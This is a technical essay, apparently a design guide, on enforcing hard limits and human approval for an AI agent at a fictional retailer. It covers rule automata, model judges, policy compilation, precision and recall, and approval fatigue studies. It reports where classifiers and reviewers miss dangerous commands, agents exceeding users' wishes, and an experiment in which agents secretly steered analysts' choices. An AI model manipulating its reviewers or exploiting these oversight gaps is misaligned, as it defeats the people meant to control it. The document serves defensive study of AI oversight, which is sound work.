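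Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Tiffany et al. and Zhang et al. both assume that no call can bypass their checks. In practice, a company has to make that true by finding and closing the other routes to each action. Limited credentials are useful because they still apply on routes the company missed. So it makes sense to enforce the most important limits in two places, with the credentials enforcing the coarse part and a gateway or the target system checking the conditions.

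### Rules that need a memory

A check on P1 closures needs one call and one current record. Other rules depend on what the agent did earlier. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". A list of permitted tools would have to include the payment tool, and the agent could then send any amount to anyone. A tighter rule has to use what the agent found in the transaction history:

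```
first:  list_transactions, and save the result as T
then:   send_money, only to a sender in T
        and only for an amount that this sender paid last week
```

Their system turns such a policy into an automaton, a set of states connected by permitted calls. The agent starts in a state where it can only list transactions. Once the result arrives, the system saves it and moves to a state that permits the matching payment. It refuses any call that the current state does not permit.

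Sometimes an earlier call fits more than one part of the policy. For example, an agent might have to forward one company's invoice and answer a question from Bob, and both jobs begin with a search of the inbox. After the first search, the system cannot determine which job it was for, so it keeps both possibilities. When the agent later forwards a message, the system checks which search returned the invoice and drops the other possibility.

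A language model writes new Sapien policies for each task, whereas Brackley's limits stay the same across tasks, but the same kind of memory would work for fixed rules. In an analysis that assumed an attacker had full control of the agent, Sapien's policies ruled out 64.6 per cent of attacks on long tasks, compared with 32.4 per cent for a list of permitted tools. Memory does not explain the whole difference, because Sapien also restricts the arguments of each call.

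The system must also record which approvals have been used. In Yu and colleagues' software, even a failed attempt uses up the customer's approval. The agent must then ask again, because its next attempt may differ from what the customer accepted. The same reasoning applies to Brackley's manager, who approved one particular restoration of the payment service at 02:25. This record must survive a restart and cover every copy of the agent. Otherwise, two copies could each act on the same approval.

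A monitor cannot enforce every kind of rule, however good its memory. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies the limit for monitors that watch a program run and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if every breach becomes definite at a specific step, given what has happened so far. "Never pay after 18:00" and "never edit a record without reading it first" both meet this condition.

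The rule "Every customer who was charged twice eventually gets a refund" does not qualify as a hard limit, because it is never too late to comply. A deadline would make a breach visible, but blocking the agent's tool calls still would not send the refund. Tiffany and colleagues accept the same restriction, as their system does nothing about an agent that stops working. Besides hard limits on what the agent may do, Brackley therefore needs reminders and alarms for the tasks it must complete.

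### Fixed rules and model judges

A company could instead use a second model to judge each call. PolicyGuard, a research system, turns a written policy into checklists and has a model read the whole conversation before each call that would change data. Yu and colleagues built their own version and compared it with their fixed rules over 250 airline runs.

| | Fixed rules | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
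| Average time per run | 21.3 seconds | 37.1 seconds |
| Extra model calls while the agent worked | 0 | 347 |
| Successful runs | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Tasks solved in all five attempts | 32.0% | 38.0% |

The judge made the runs 74 per cent longer on average and refused 173 of the 347 calls it examined. Neither difference in success is distinguishable from chance. When the researchers used a local model as the judge, however, the share of tasks solved in all five attempts dropped to 16.0 per cent, clearly below the result for fixed rules. The comparison comes from the rival method's designers, who used their own reconstruction of PolicyGuard, so it is better evidence of a judge's drawbacks than of how well the best judge could perform.

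Nobody can say in advance which calls a judging model will refuse, and replacing the model may change the limit without anyone editing a rule. The judge may also misread the same conversation that misled the agent. Delay is a weaker objection, since an extra 16 seconds during an incident would hardly matter for Brackley.

Sapien uses a judge for narrow yes-or-no questions that no database field can answer, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The judge receives only the text it needs for the question. Fixed rules still determine who may receive the email, even if the judge wrongly answers yes. If the judge wrongly answers no, a legitimate action is blocked. In tests, a judge rejected a change to a rent "standing order" because the bank's data recorded it as a one-time payment. Fixed rules also made overly literal mistakes in the same tests. One looked for "London Luxury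 Hotel" when the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also combines the two methods. Its permission rules run before a classifier, a model that judges actions, and it always denies some categories of action. To preserve a hard limit in any such combination, a judge may turn "allow" into "ask" or "deny" but may never overturn a denial. Plug-ins in Jin and colleagues' system have this kind of power, since they can refuse a call or send a permitted one to a person. Brackley could use a judge like this on refunds during working hours. It might detect that the agent has picked the wrong customer, while the fixed rule would still block every refund at midnight.

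## Turning a written policy into rules that work

A fixed rule gives the same verdict every time, even when its author has made a mistake. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a system that checks agents' tools against rules written in a logic language, and warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A wrong rule, a missing exception or an incomplete fact can produce a wrong verdict. In the paper's experiments, the rules took almost no time to run. More effort went into choosing the vocabulary, writing the rules and their exceptions, and checking the results.

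### "Critical changes need approval"

Brackley's fourth limit began as the sentence "Critical changes need approval". Software can't apply that sentence until someone has decided what its words mean.

Brackley first has to say which actions count as changes. Installing a release or editing a setting clearly counts. A restart alters nothing permanently, but it could interrupt card payments for a minute, so Brackley counts restarts too. It also counts any use of the tool that runs arbitrary commands, because a command can do any of these.

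The word "critical" has to be tied to a field that the check can read. Brackley uses the system that the change affects, which the check looks up in the CMDB. The agent can't edit the CMDB directly, so it can't corrupt the record by mistake. A change request usually has a risk rating, but the agent fills in the request, so using that rating would make the limit depend on the agent's opinion.

Approval has to come from a manager on a list, and a colleague's "looks fine" in the chat channel doesn't count. It applies to one exact call and lasts 30 minutes, since a manager who agreed to a restart last night was judging a situation that may have passed. The resulting rule is much longer than the sentence:

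```
ask:     install_release, restore_release, edit_setting,
         restart_service, run_command
when:    the target belongs to the website, the payment service
         or the warehouse system, or its system is unknown
unless:  a listed manager accepted this exact call in the last
         30 minutes, and nobody has used the approval yet
reason:  "Critical changes need approval"
```

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called FORGE with a simpler rule of this kind, which denies any protected call that has no approval. But the rule doesn't apply to a call that someone forgot to list as protected. Brackley's rule avoids this problem for servers missing from the CMDB by treating an unknown system as critical.

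The definition still only approximates what the managers care about. A spelling correction on the website now needs a manager's approval, but a change to the company's login service doesn't, even though a fault there could stop customers from ordering. Brackley could add the login service to the list once someone notices that it's missing.

### Conditions that need judgement

Some policy wording doesn't correspond to any data field that a rule could check. *DRIP-R* (2026), a set of test tasks built on Amazon's returns policy, defines a policy statement as ambiguous if it permits more than one valid interpretation depending on context. A rule can use the purchase date to check whether a return is in time, but it has no similar field for deciding whether a customer's circumstances deserve an exception. At Brackley, "busy" in "avoid risky changes in busy periods" could mean more than 200 orders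 an hour, but "risky" would remain a matter of opinion.

People often disagree about whether an agent has followed a policy. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human annotators judged whether agents complied with policy in the tau2-bench customer-service tasks, and their raw agreement was only 65 to 74 per cent. None of the automated evaluators matched the human labels better than a dummy that always answered "compliant". The paper recommends turning each policy clause into a condition that software can check against single events, and separating the parts that are open to interpretation.

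Language models are not yet reliable enough to do this sorting alone. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked several models which rules a machine could check. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases. But of 73 rules for agents, GPT-4o called 62 checkable and a Llama model called 48. Of 231 statements from regulations, GPT-4o called 41 checkable and the Llama model called 145. Keeping only the rules that all the models called checkable didn't fully solve the problem, because the models tended to make the same mistakes on the agent rules. About one in six of the rules they agreed on actually needed judgement. Models newer than GPT-4o may do better, but it seems wise for a person to make the final sort.

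Mistakes at this stage carry through to the rules. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which uses language models to turn policy documents into rules, acknowledges that ambiguous or context-dependent wording can produce incomplete or incorrect rules. When a clause needs judgement, Brackley can leave it in the agent's instructions, send the cases it covers to a person, or replace it with a stricter condition that software can check. A stricter condition makes sense only if the company can accept more legitimate actions being blocked.

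### Compiling a policy automatically

NOMOS, the software by Yu and colleagues that turned the airline policy into rules, automates much of the drafting. It works in four steps:

1. Ordinary software splits the policy document into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It has to choose from a fixed list of conditions that a person prepared in advance, such as "the cabin is basic economy". The model goes through the policy five times, because its answers vary.
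3. Ordinary software compares each proposed rule with the list of tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects the defective ones. It then keeps the rules that a majority of the five attempts produced.
4. The software writes the remaining rules to a file.

The fixed list prevents one serious kind of mistake. When the model could write rules freely, it sometimes reversed them, so they blocked the permitted case. Now it can only complete the phrase "block when", and software works out the rest.

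In the third step, the software found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline (36.7 per cent) and 7 of 53 for the online shop (13.2 per cent).

| Defect | Airline | Shop | Effect if enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule covers every tool, and nothing narrows it down | 11 | 2 | Restricts tools that the clause never mentions |
| The condition reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 | Blocks the tool permanently |
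| No tool can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 | Blocks the tools permanently |
| The rule demands the customer's confirmation for a lookup | 5 | 0 | The agent needs a "yes" to check a flight's status |
| The rule blocks the tools needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 | The agent can never proceed |

The last defect came from a reasonable sentence in the shop's policy, which tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two lookups that authenticate a customer, so no conversation could have got past its first step. The repair exempted those two lookups from the rule.

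Only 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules reached the final file, but this makes the model's work look worse than it was, because most of the missing candidates were duplicates from the five attempts (42 for the airline and 45 for the shop). The software rejected another 27 airline candidates and 3 shop candidates. A separate run, in which Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks, gives a better measure of the danger. In that run, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could never have worked.

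Using a stronger model did not remove the need to check the rules. When Yu and colleagues used a leading commercial model for the second step, 6 of its 91 candidate rules for the airline referred to arguments that their tools did not have. Another rule required authentication in a system with no authentication tool, and would have blocked all 14 of the airline's tools.

These checks take little compute because they compare only names, such as those of tools and arguments. They examine one rule at a time, so they can miss two rules that each look sound but block each other. They also can't establish that a rule means the same thing as the policy sentence it came from.

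### Rules that run but mean the wrong thing

While developing NOMOS, Yu and colleagues compiled a telecoms policy that tells the agent to ask for payment only after checking that the bill is overdue. The compiler produced a rule that passed every structural check but banned payment requests for overdue bills, the only bills that should prompt one.

Replaying old transcripts exposed the mistake. In runs that an agent without any rules had completed successfully, the ban would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition also applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it was correct and refused none of 44 calls. The right fix was therefore to remove the condition from the payment-request tool and keep it on the other.

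Structural tests can miss rules that grant more access than the written policy allows. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) describes a test on 120 data-access rules with inserted errors. Each rule gave access to more than its source sentence allowed, such as a patient's whole record instead of an identifier. An earlier system's structural tests caught 11 of the 120.

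Their own system also translates each rule back into plain English, then uses the same model in a separate call to check whether the original sentence states it. This check and a few simple automatic tests sent 10.5 per cent of 714 policy sentences, or about 75, to a person for review. Those included 26 of the 31 sentences that the system had translated wrongly. The researchers decided which translations were wrong themselves, with a model's help, so outsiders might count differently.

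Brackley has few enough limits to do this by hand. An engineer can read the approval rule aloud as "the agent must ask before it restarts anything on the website", and the manager who wrote the policy can say whether that is what they meant. Palumbo and colleagues also check the reverse, that every requirement in the policy has at least one rule.

A correct rule can still fail in the software that enforces it. Habib and colleagues loaded their rules into a reference system from NIST, the American standards agency. The system can't evaluate conditions such as "after registration closes", so a plain export would have granted 98 of 715 permissions at all times instead of only when their conditions were met. The researchers recommend a strict export that withholds those permissions and leaves the application to check the conditions.

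### How often a block is right

Two measures describe how well a limit separates forbidden calls from permitted ones:

`precision = forbidden calls blocked ÷ all calls blocked`

`recall = forbidden calls blocked ÷ all forbidden calls`

False blocks lower a check's precision, while missed violations lower its recall. Reddy and colleagues measured the precision of each airline check by comparing its blocks with the benchmark's reference solutions. A block counted as correct if the reference solution did not make the blocked change either. They audited the four checks from their main experiment and a fifth, on basic economy tickets, that they had considered but left out.

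| What the check enforces | Blocks | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only where the fare rules allow it | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| No change in the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Basic economy restrictions | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| No change to a record before reading it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance and charges | 42 | 2 | 5% |

The baggage check was wrong 40 times out of 42. But the four checks together raised the agent's success rate by 12 points, so an operator who looked only at the overall result would have kept it. The cancellation check was right all 161 times. This is strong evidence, though not quite as strong as 161 separate cases would be, because the agents attempted the same 50 tasks many times.

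Precision is hard to achieve when forbidden calls are rare. Suppose Brackley's agent makes 10,000 calls a day, of which 10 are forbidden. A rule blocks all 10, but it also mistakenly blocks 1 per cent of the other 9,990, or about 100 calls. Its recall is 100 per cent, but its precision is 10 ÷ 110, or about 9 per cent. To reach 90 per cent precision, the rule could make only about one false block a day.

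Precision also depends on the agent's behaviour. If a better model cut the forbidden calls to one a day, the precision of the same rule would drop to about 1 per cent, although the rule would be no worse than before. Brackley should therefore also count false blocks and consider how much harm each one does. It might tolerate a hundred delayed log searches, but not a hundred customers waiting for refunds. Narrow rules produce far fewer false blocks. If a rule applies to only 50 calls a day, an error rate of 1 per cent means one false block every two days.

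Recall is harder to measure because a missed violation leaves no refusal in the log, so someone has to examine the actions that went through. Yu and colleagues did this with the hand-written rules they had used to count violations. In the runs without enforcement, NOMOS's rules would have blocked 228 of the 234 airline calls that the hand-written rules forbade (97 per cent recall) and 153 of the 190 shop calls (81 per cent).

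The airline rules had perfect precision by the same comparison, but the hand-written set contained the same overly broad rule on basic economy tickets as the compiled set, so wrongly blocked cabin upgrades counted as correct blocks. Comparing two sets of rules can't reveal a misreading of the policy that both share. The mistake emerged only when the researchers had another model review individual refusals and then checked its objections against the policy and the records.

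### Testing before the limit goes live

Tests should begin with cases close to the boundary, each with a verdict written down in advance. For Brackley's approval rule, these would include approvals that are 29 and 31 minutes old, an approval the agent has already used, and an approval for version 4.1 when the agent asks to install 4.2. One test should run with the CMDB switched off. Another should use a call with valid approval, because a rule that blocked everything would pass every test of forbidden actions.

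Ravindran and Deochake recommend mutation tests, in which an engineer deliberately breaks a rule to check whether any test fails. If someone deletes the words "and nobody has used the approval yet" and every test still passes, a test is missing. They also recommend scenarios written by independent authors, who are less likely to share the rule writer's misreading.

The scenarios should include sequences of actions. Reading a customer database and updating an outside project page may each be acceptable, but copying the customer records to that page is not. When Ravindran and Deochake removed the rules about combinations of actions from one version of their system, it still judged all 12 single-action scenarios correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step ones.

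The next step is to replay the existing transcripts against the rules, which requires no new test cases. Yu and colleagues flag a rule for a given tool if it would have refused at least 90 per cent of that tool's calls in successful runs. None of the final airline or shop rules reached that threshold, though one would have refused 5 of 6 bookings. One guarded tool never appeared in a successful run, so replay could not test its rules. A lower threshold would be sensible for Brackley, where a rule that refused half of all legitimate restarts would be a serious problem. Replay also can't predict what the agent would have done after a refusal, because the rest of the transcript stays the same.

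In log-only mode, the enforcement point records its verdict on each live call but lets the call through. Brackley might run a new rule this way for two weeks while an engineer reads every call the rule would have blocked. This tests the rule on current work and data, and it finds missing CMDB entries before they delay a repair. However, the rule doesn't block anything during the trial, and if the agent attempts a forbidden change only once a month, two weeks may not include one.

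Someone therefore has to attempt the forbidden action deliberately in a test copy of the systems. An engineer first sends the call directly through each tool that could make the change, then instructs the agent to make it. The engineer should check the target system afterwards, because a log entry may read "deny" even though the new release is running.

### Ownership, versions and review

Each limit needs an owner who can decide what it means. At Brackley, the head of IT operations owns the policy sentence about critical changes, and an engineer maintains the rule. Both must agree to each change to the rule. The rule file holds the policy sentence, the owners' names, a version number and the date of the next review.

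The log should also record the rule version. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, requires each decision to include the rule version, the result and the justification. Without the version, an engineer who reruns a disputed January decision in March may get a different result and not know why.

Changes to tools and fields can disable a rule without any visible error. In another of Yu and colleagues' tests, the compiler attached a rule that read the argument `recipient` to an email tool whose argument was called `recipients`. The rule never found its data, so it refused nothing in any run. An update to Brackley's ticketing or payment software could rename a field and have the same effect. NOMOS reduces this risk by comparing the arguments whenever it compiles the rules, and it repeats most of its other structural checks each time it loads a rule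 file, even a hand-edited one. Brackley could also refuse to connect a new tool until someone has assigned it to the relevant limits or recorded why none apply. That step would have caught the tool for "goodwill adjustments".

Replay and log-only running should be repeated whenever the model changes, even if the rules haven't. Reddy and colleagues chose their four checks using a small model. When they applied the same checks to gpt-5.2, the overall result improved, but on three tasks where the checks intervened, the agent did worse than without them. A different model proposes different calls, and some of them will fall under parts of a rule that nobody has tested.

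Testing sometimes shows that the policy itself needs to change. Yu and colleagues wrote a banking policy that required a separate confirmation before each change, then found that their single-instruction test tasks gave the customer no chance to confirm. They rewrote the clause so that the customer's request was enough, compiled the rules again and published both versions. If Brackley's managers decide that spelling corrections on the website don't need their approval, they should likewise change the written policy first and then the rule, so that the agent's instructions and the enforcement point stay consistent.

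## Human approval of critical changes

Brackley's rule on critical changes identifies requests to restart the payment service, but a manager must judge whether a restart is a good idea. The limit therefore works only if the manager notices when the agent has proposed something harmful. Experiments suggest that reviewers often miss harmful proposals, and that how often they do depends largely on the number of requests they see and the information each one contains.

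### Which actions need a person

A manager who had to approve every log search would soon stop reading the requests. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance for agent builders, therefore sorts actions into three tiers by their impact and how easy they are to reverse.

| Tier | Kind of action | What happens | Example at Brackley |
|---|---|---|---|
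| Autonomous | Low risk and reversible | The action runs | Restarting a test server |
| Notify | Medium risk | The action runs and an operator hears about it | Adding disk space to the reporting server |
| Approve | High risk or irreversible | The action waits for a person's explicit approval | Restoring an earlier version of the payment service |

The notify tier doesn't block any actions, so it can't serve as a hard limit. It suits actions that someone could undo before they cause much harm.

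*Set Human Oversight*, by HiveMQ, which sells software for moving factory data, recommends judging whether an action is reversible by asking how long it would take to restore the previous state and whether anything outside the system will act on the result before then. Brackley can correct a wrong price in its database within seconds, but customers may already have ordered at that price. HiveMQ also advises classifying an action by the widest effect it could have. If a tool can change a setting on one server or on all of them, a condition in the rule can require approval only for changes to all of them.

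The number of categories is a compromise. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones become a burden to maintain.

People who set an agent's permissions themselves tend to require approval for actions rather than allow or forbid them outright. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 35 people from outside the software industry chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. If a company did the same, a manager would still have to review most actions despite the tiers.

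### From request to approval

When the agent asks to restore the payment service early on Saturday, the enforcement point stores the call instead of passing it on, and sends the manager a request like this:

```
call:        restore_release(service: "payments", version: "4.1")
effect:      replaces version 4.2, installed on Friday evening;
             card payments stop for about one minute
reason:      card payments have failed since 02:10
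undo:        reinstall 4.2, about five minutes
approver:    a listed manager who did not set the agent this task
no answer:   alert a second manager at 02:34, refuse at 02:54
```

The approver should be someone other than the requester. The agent can't approve its own calls, but an engineer could still tell it to install a release and then approve the installation without anyone else reviewing the decision. For the same reason, finance departments have long had a clerk enter each payment and someone else release it. This is harder at night, when the only person awake who understands the payment service may be the engineer who gave the instruction. Brackley therefore needs at least two managers on its list who can be reached at weekends.

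An approval has to apply to one exact call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval system that ties each approval to the arguments the reviewer saw, and checks again if they change. One way to do this is to compute a short code from the tool's name and arguments, store it with the approval, and compute it again just before the call runs. If a manager approved a different version and the agent then asks for version 4.0, the codes differ and the manager gets a new request.

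The same arguments can still produce a different action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. If the script changes after the manager approves the command, the arguments still match. Brackley could include the script's contents in the code, or keep general-purpose commands out of its approval process and offer the agent specific tools instead.

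The gate also needs two time limits, one for approvals and one for unanswered requests. Brackley's 30-minute approval limit starts when the manager accepts. The approval should lapse sooner if someone uses it or if the situation changes, for instance because an engineer has already restored version 4.1 by hand. If nobody answers a request in time, AWS recommends passing it to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, so that the agent doesn't wait indefinitely for an absent manager.

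For a hard limit, that default has to be refusal. HiveMQ's product lets customers choose to continue, skip or reject, but by default it continues after five minutes, as if someone had approved the action. HiveMQ recommends rejection for high-impact actions. For unstaffed hours, it also suggests a short wait followed by "continue", but only for actions that can tolerate running without approval. Brackley's critical changes can't, and a setting like that would have removed the limit on Saturday night.

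Refusing a request can still cause harm. In one of HiveMQ's own examples, the agent asks to stop a production line because quality checks have failed, and the line keeps running if nobody answers within ten minutes. Anyone who puts an emergency stop behind an approval gate should first compare the damage from an unnecessary stop with the damage from a late one. At Brackley, a refusal at 02:54 would leave customers unable to pay, so the gate should call the engineer on duty as soon as it refuses.

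A manager who refuses a request also needs a way to say what was wrong with it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. If Brackley's manager rejects a restart because the diagnosis is wrong, but the agent learns only that the restart was refused, its next request may be a different repair based on the same wrong diagnosis. AWS recommends recording who decided, when and why, and monitoring the length of the approval queue.

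### What the approver sees

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the approval screen affects decisions. Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to judge 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copied raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asked to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name were all acceptable, and only the file's history made the request forbidden.

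| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

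Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. The further drop from 32.5 to 24.2 per cent could be chance, because only 20 people used each screen. Stating the consequence didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fullest screens. Even so, the results give Brackley a good reason to show recent history. A request to install version 4.2 looks routine unless the screen also shows that the agent changed the address of the order database an hour earlier.

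Approval prompts often show a command without its effect on the user's files, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which counts uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of the 290 reports it analyses. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control, particularly between academic and commercial systems.

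AWS would include the agent's reasoning in the request, along with the action, its likely impact and the history. The reasoning can save the manager time, but it may also lead the manager to approve a bad change. Anthropic built an automated reviewer for its programming agent that doesn't see the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that including both made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes.

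People are open to the same influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reported in October 2026 on an Anthropic experiment in which 50 analysts used an agent to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. Researchers had secretly told each agent to argue for one of two reasonable methods at four points in the analysis. The analysts chose the agent's method 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected without any influence. Among those who had already stated a preference, 60 per cent switched when the agent argued for the other method.

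TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that both methods were defensible, so the analysts weren't wrong to agree. The effect on their final recommendation was also weaker. But a manager at 02:20 has less time than those analysts had. It seems sensible to put the recorded facts at the top of the request and the agent's argument underneath, clearly labelled as the agent's account.

### The Anthropic study of 1,053 testers

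Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. The largest test of it so far appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Until then, Claude Code asked most users for permission before running commands or changing files. Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous.

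Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and approved or refused the agent's requests. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though the command never ran.

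Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the dangerous command they were shown. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). About 17 per cent of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people. Fatigue could explain the lower refusal rate, but testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start.

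Anthropic's usage data is consistent with this. Users approve 97 per cent of individual permission prompts, which doesn't prove carelessness by itself, since most commands are probably safe. However, they reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. They may reject a plan because they prefer another method, rather than because it's dangerous, but they evidently read it. Brackley could therefore ask the manager to approve one repair plan in plain language, with the exact calls listed below it, instead of five separate commands.

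Many users had also weakened the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5 per cent who allowed any command and another 43 per cent whose rules were almost as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. About 62 per cent had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. In a company, only the owner of a limit should be able to loosen it, because a manager who can click "don't ask again" when answering requests may soon disable the approval gate.

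The study has weaknesses as a comparison between people and software. Anthropic was testing its own product just as it made that product the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in this test, which matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. For ordinary work, its March article reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff.

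The classifier's 89 per cent also depends on the commands being clearly dangerous. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17 per cent of them. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation on deliberately ambiguous tasks, reports a much higher miss rate, partly because the classifier didn't check some file edits.

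The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that the classifier was better than constant prompts, but noted that it still let through 11 per cent of dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, especially those about instructions planted in material the agent reads. He responded by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which is the approach hard limits take.

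None of this explains away the 13.6 per cent figure. The sample is large enough that chance would move it by only about two points, and the testers were professionals looking at commands chosen to be plainly dangerous. Yet Anthropic advises customers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is consistent with the study only if people review a rare, important request much more carefully than one of dozens of prompts in an afternoon.

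### Whether managers would do better

Some evidence suggests that people would review requests for critical changes more carefully than other requests. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6 per cent of the respondents who answered questions about permissions said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But people are poor judges of their own attention. In the same survey, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, while 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time.

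Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) similarly found that much of the evidence from earlier experiments came from online workers with no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing their own kind of work found a weaker effect or none. On that evidence, Anthropic's testers would have been more careless than Brackley's managers.

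Expertise does not reliably protect reviewers against wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Very experienced readers gave the correct rating 82.3 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right but only 45.5 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

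*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a milder effect among pathology experts, who dropped a correct judgement in favour of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common. The 560 assessments include cases where the advice was right, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the radiologists'. The pathologists had also made their own estimate before they saw the advice, which may have protected them. Brackley could similarly have the manager check the state of the payment service before opening the agent's proposal.

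The rarity of bad requests may matter as much as the reviewer's expertise. In Yan's experiment, people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Experiment, with ordinary prompts | Unsafe or unrequested actions | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
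| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |

The tasks and participants differed too much for the table to prove that rarity was the cause. Hossain and colleagues still expect people to get used to approving when violations are rare, and at Brackley a harmful request might turn up once in several months.

Yan's results suggest that sending people fewer approval requests should help but isn't enough on its own to make them stricter. In a second group, a model handled routine actions, which reduced the prompts from 18 to 10 per person. This group approved 46.1 per cent of the unrequested actions put to them, compared with 40.3 per cent for people who saw every action. People who had written their own rules saw about 11 prompts and approved 66.8 per cent. That comparison is less reliable, because they saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask", and some of them joined after random assignment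 had ended. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone.

Brackley can test its own managers by copying the design of Anthropic's study. Once or twice a month, during the day, the gate could send them a made-up request that is plainly wrong and can never run. If managers approve it, the company learns, before a real mistake reaches them, that its fourth limit is weak. The managers should know that these tests happen, which may also keep them more attentive.

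### What a second reviewer adds

If one reviewer misses too much, a natural remedy is to require two approvals. Suppose each reviewer refuses a dangerous request with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them refuses is:

`1 − (1 − p)² = 1 − 0.864² ≈ 0.25`

If one reviewer catches 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic reports, two independent reviewers would catch about 25 per cent and five would catch about half.

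Real reviewers are seldom independent, partly because some requests are hard for everyone. If 68 per cent of reviewers would spot one dangerous command in every five, and nobody would spot the other four, a single reviewer would still catch 13.6 per cent overall, but two would catch only about 18 per cent. Two reviewers also see the same screen and read the same argument from the agent, and each may assume that the other has checked the details.

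Anthropic's results hint at this overlap even between people and software, since the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people as well. The testers refused only 6 of those 116 commands, or about 5 per cent, well below their overall rate. Adding a person's refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

A second reviewer is therefore more useful if they have different information from the first. Brackley's second manager could see only the recorded facts and the state of the payment service, without the agent's explanation or the first manager's answer. A classifier could also screen requests before either manager sees them, as long as it could not approve any. For most critical changes, one attentive manager with a good classifier is probably better than two managers who each rely on the other, particularly when the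 website is down and every extra approval takes minutes.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

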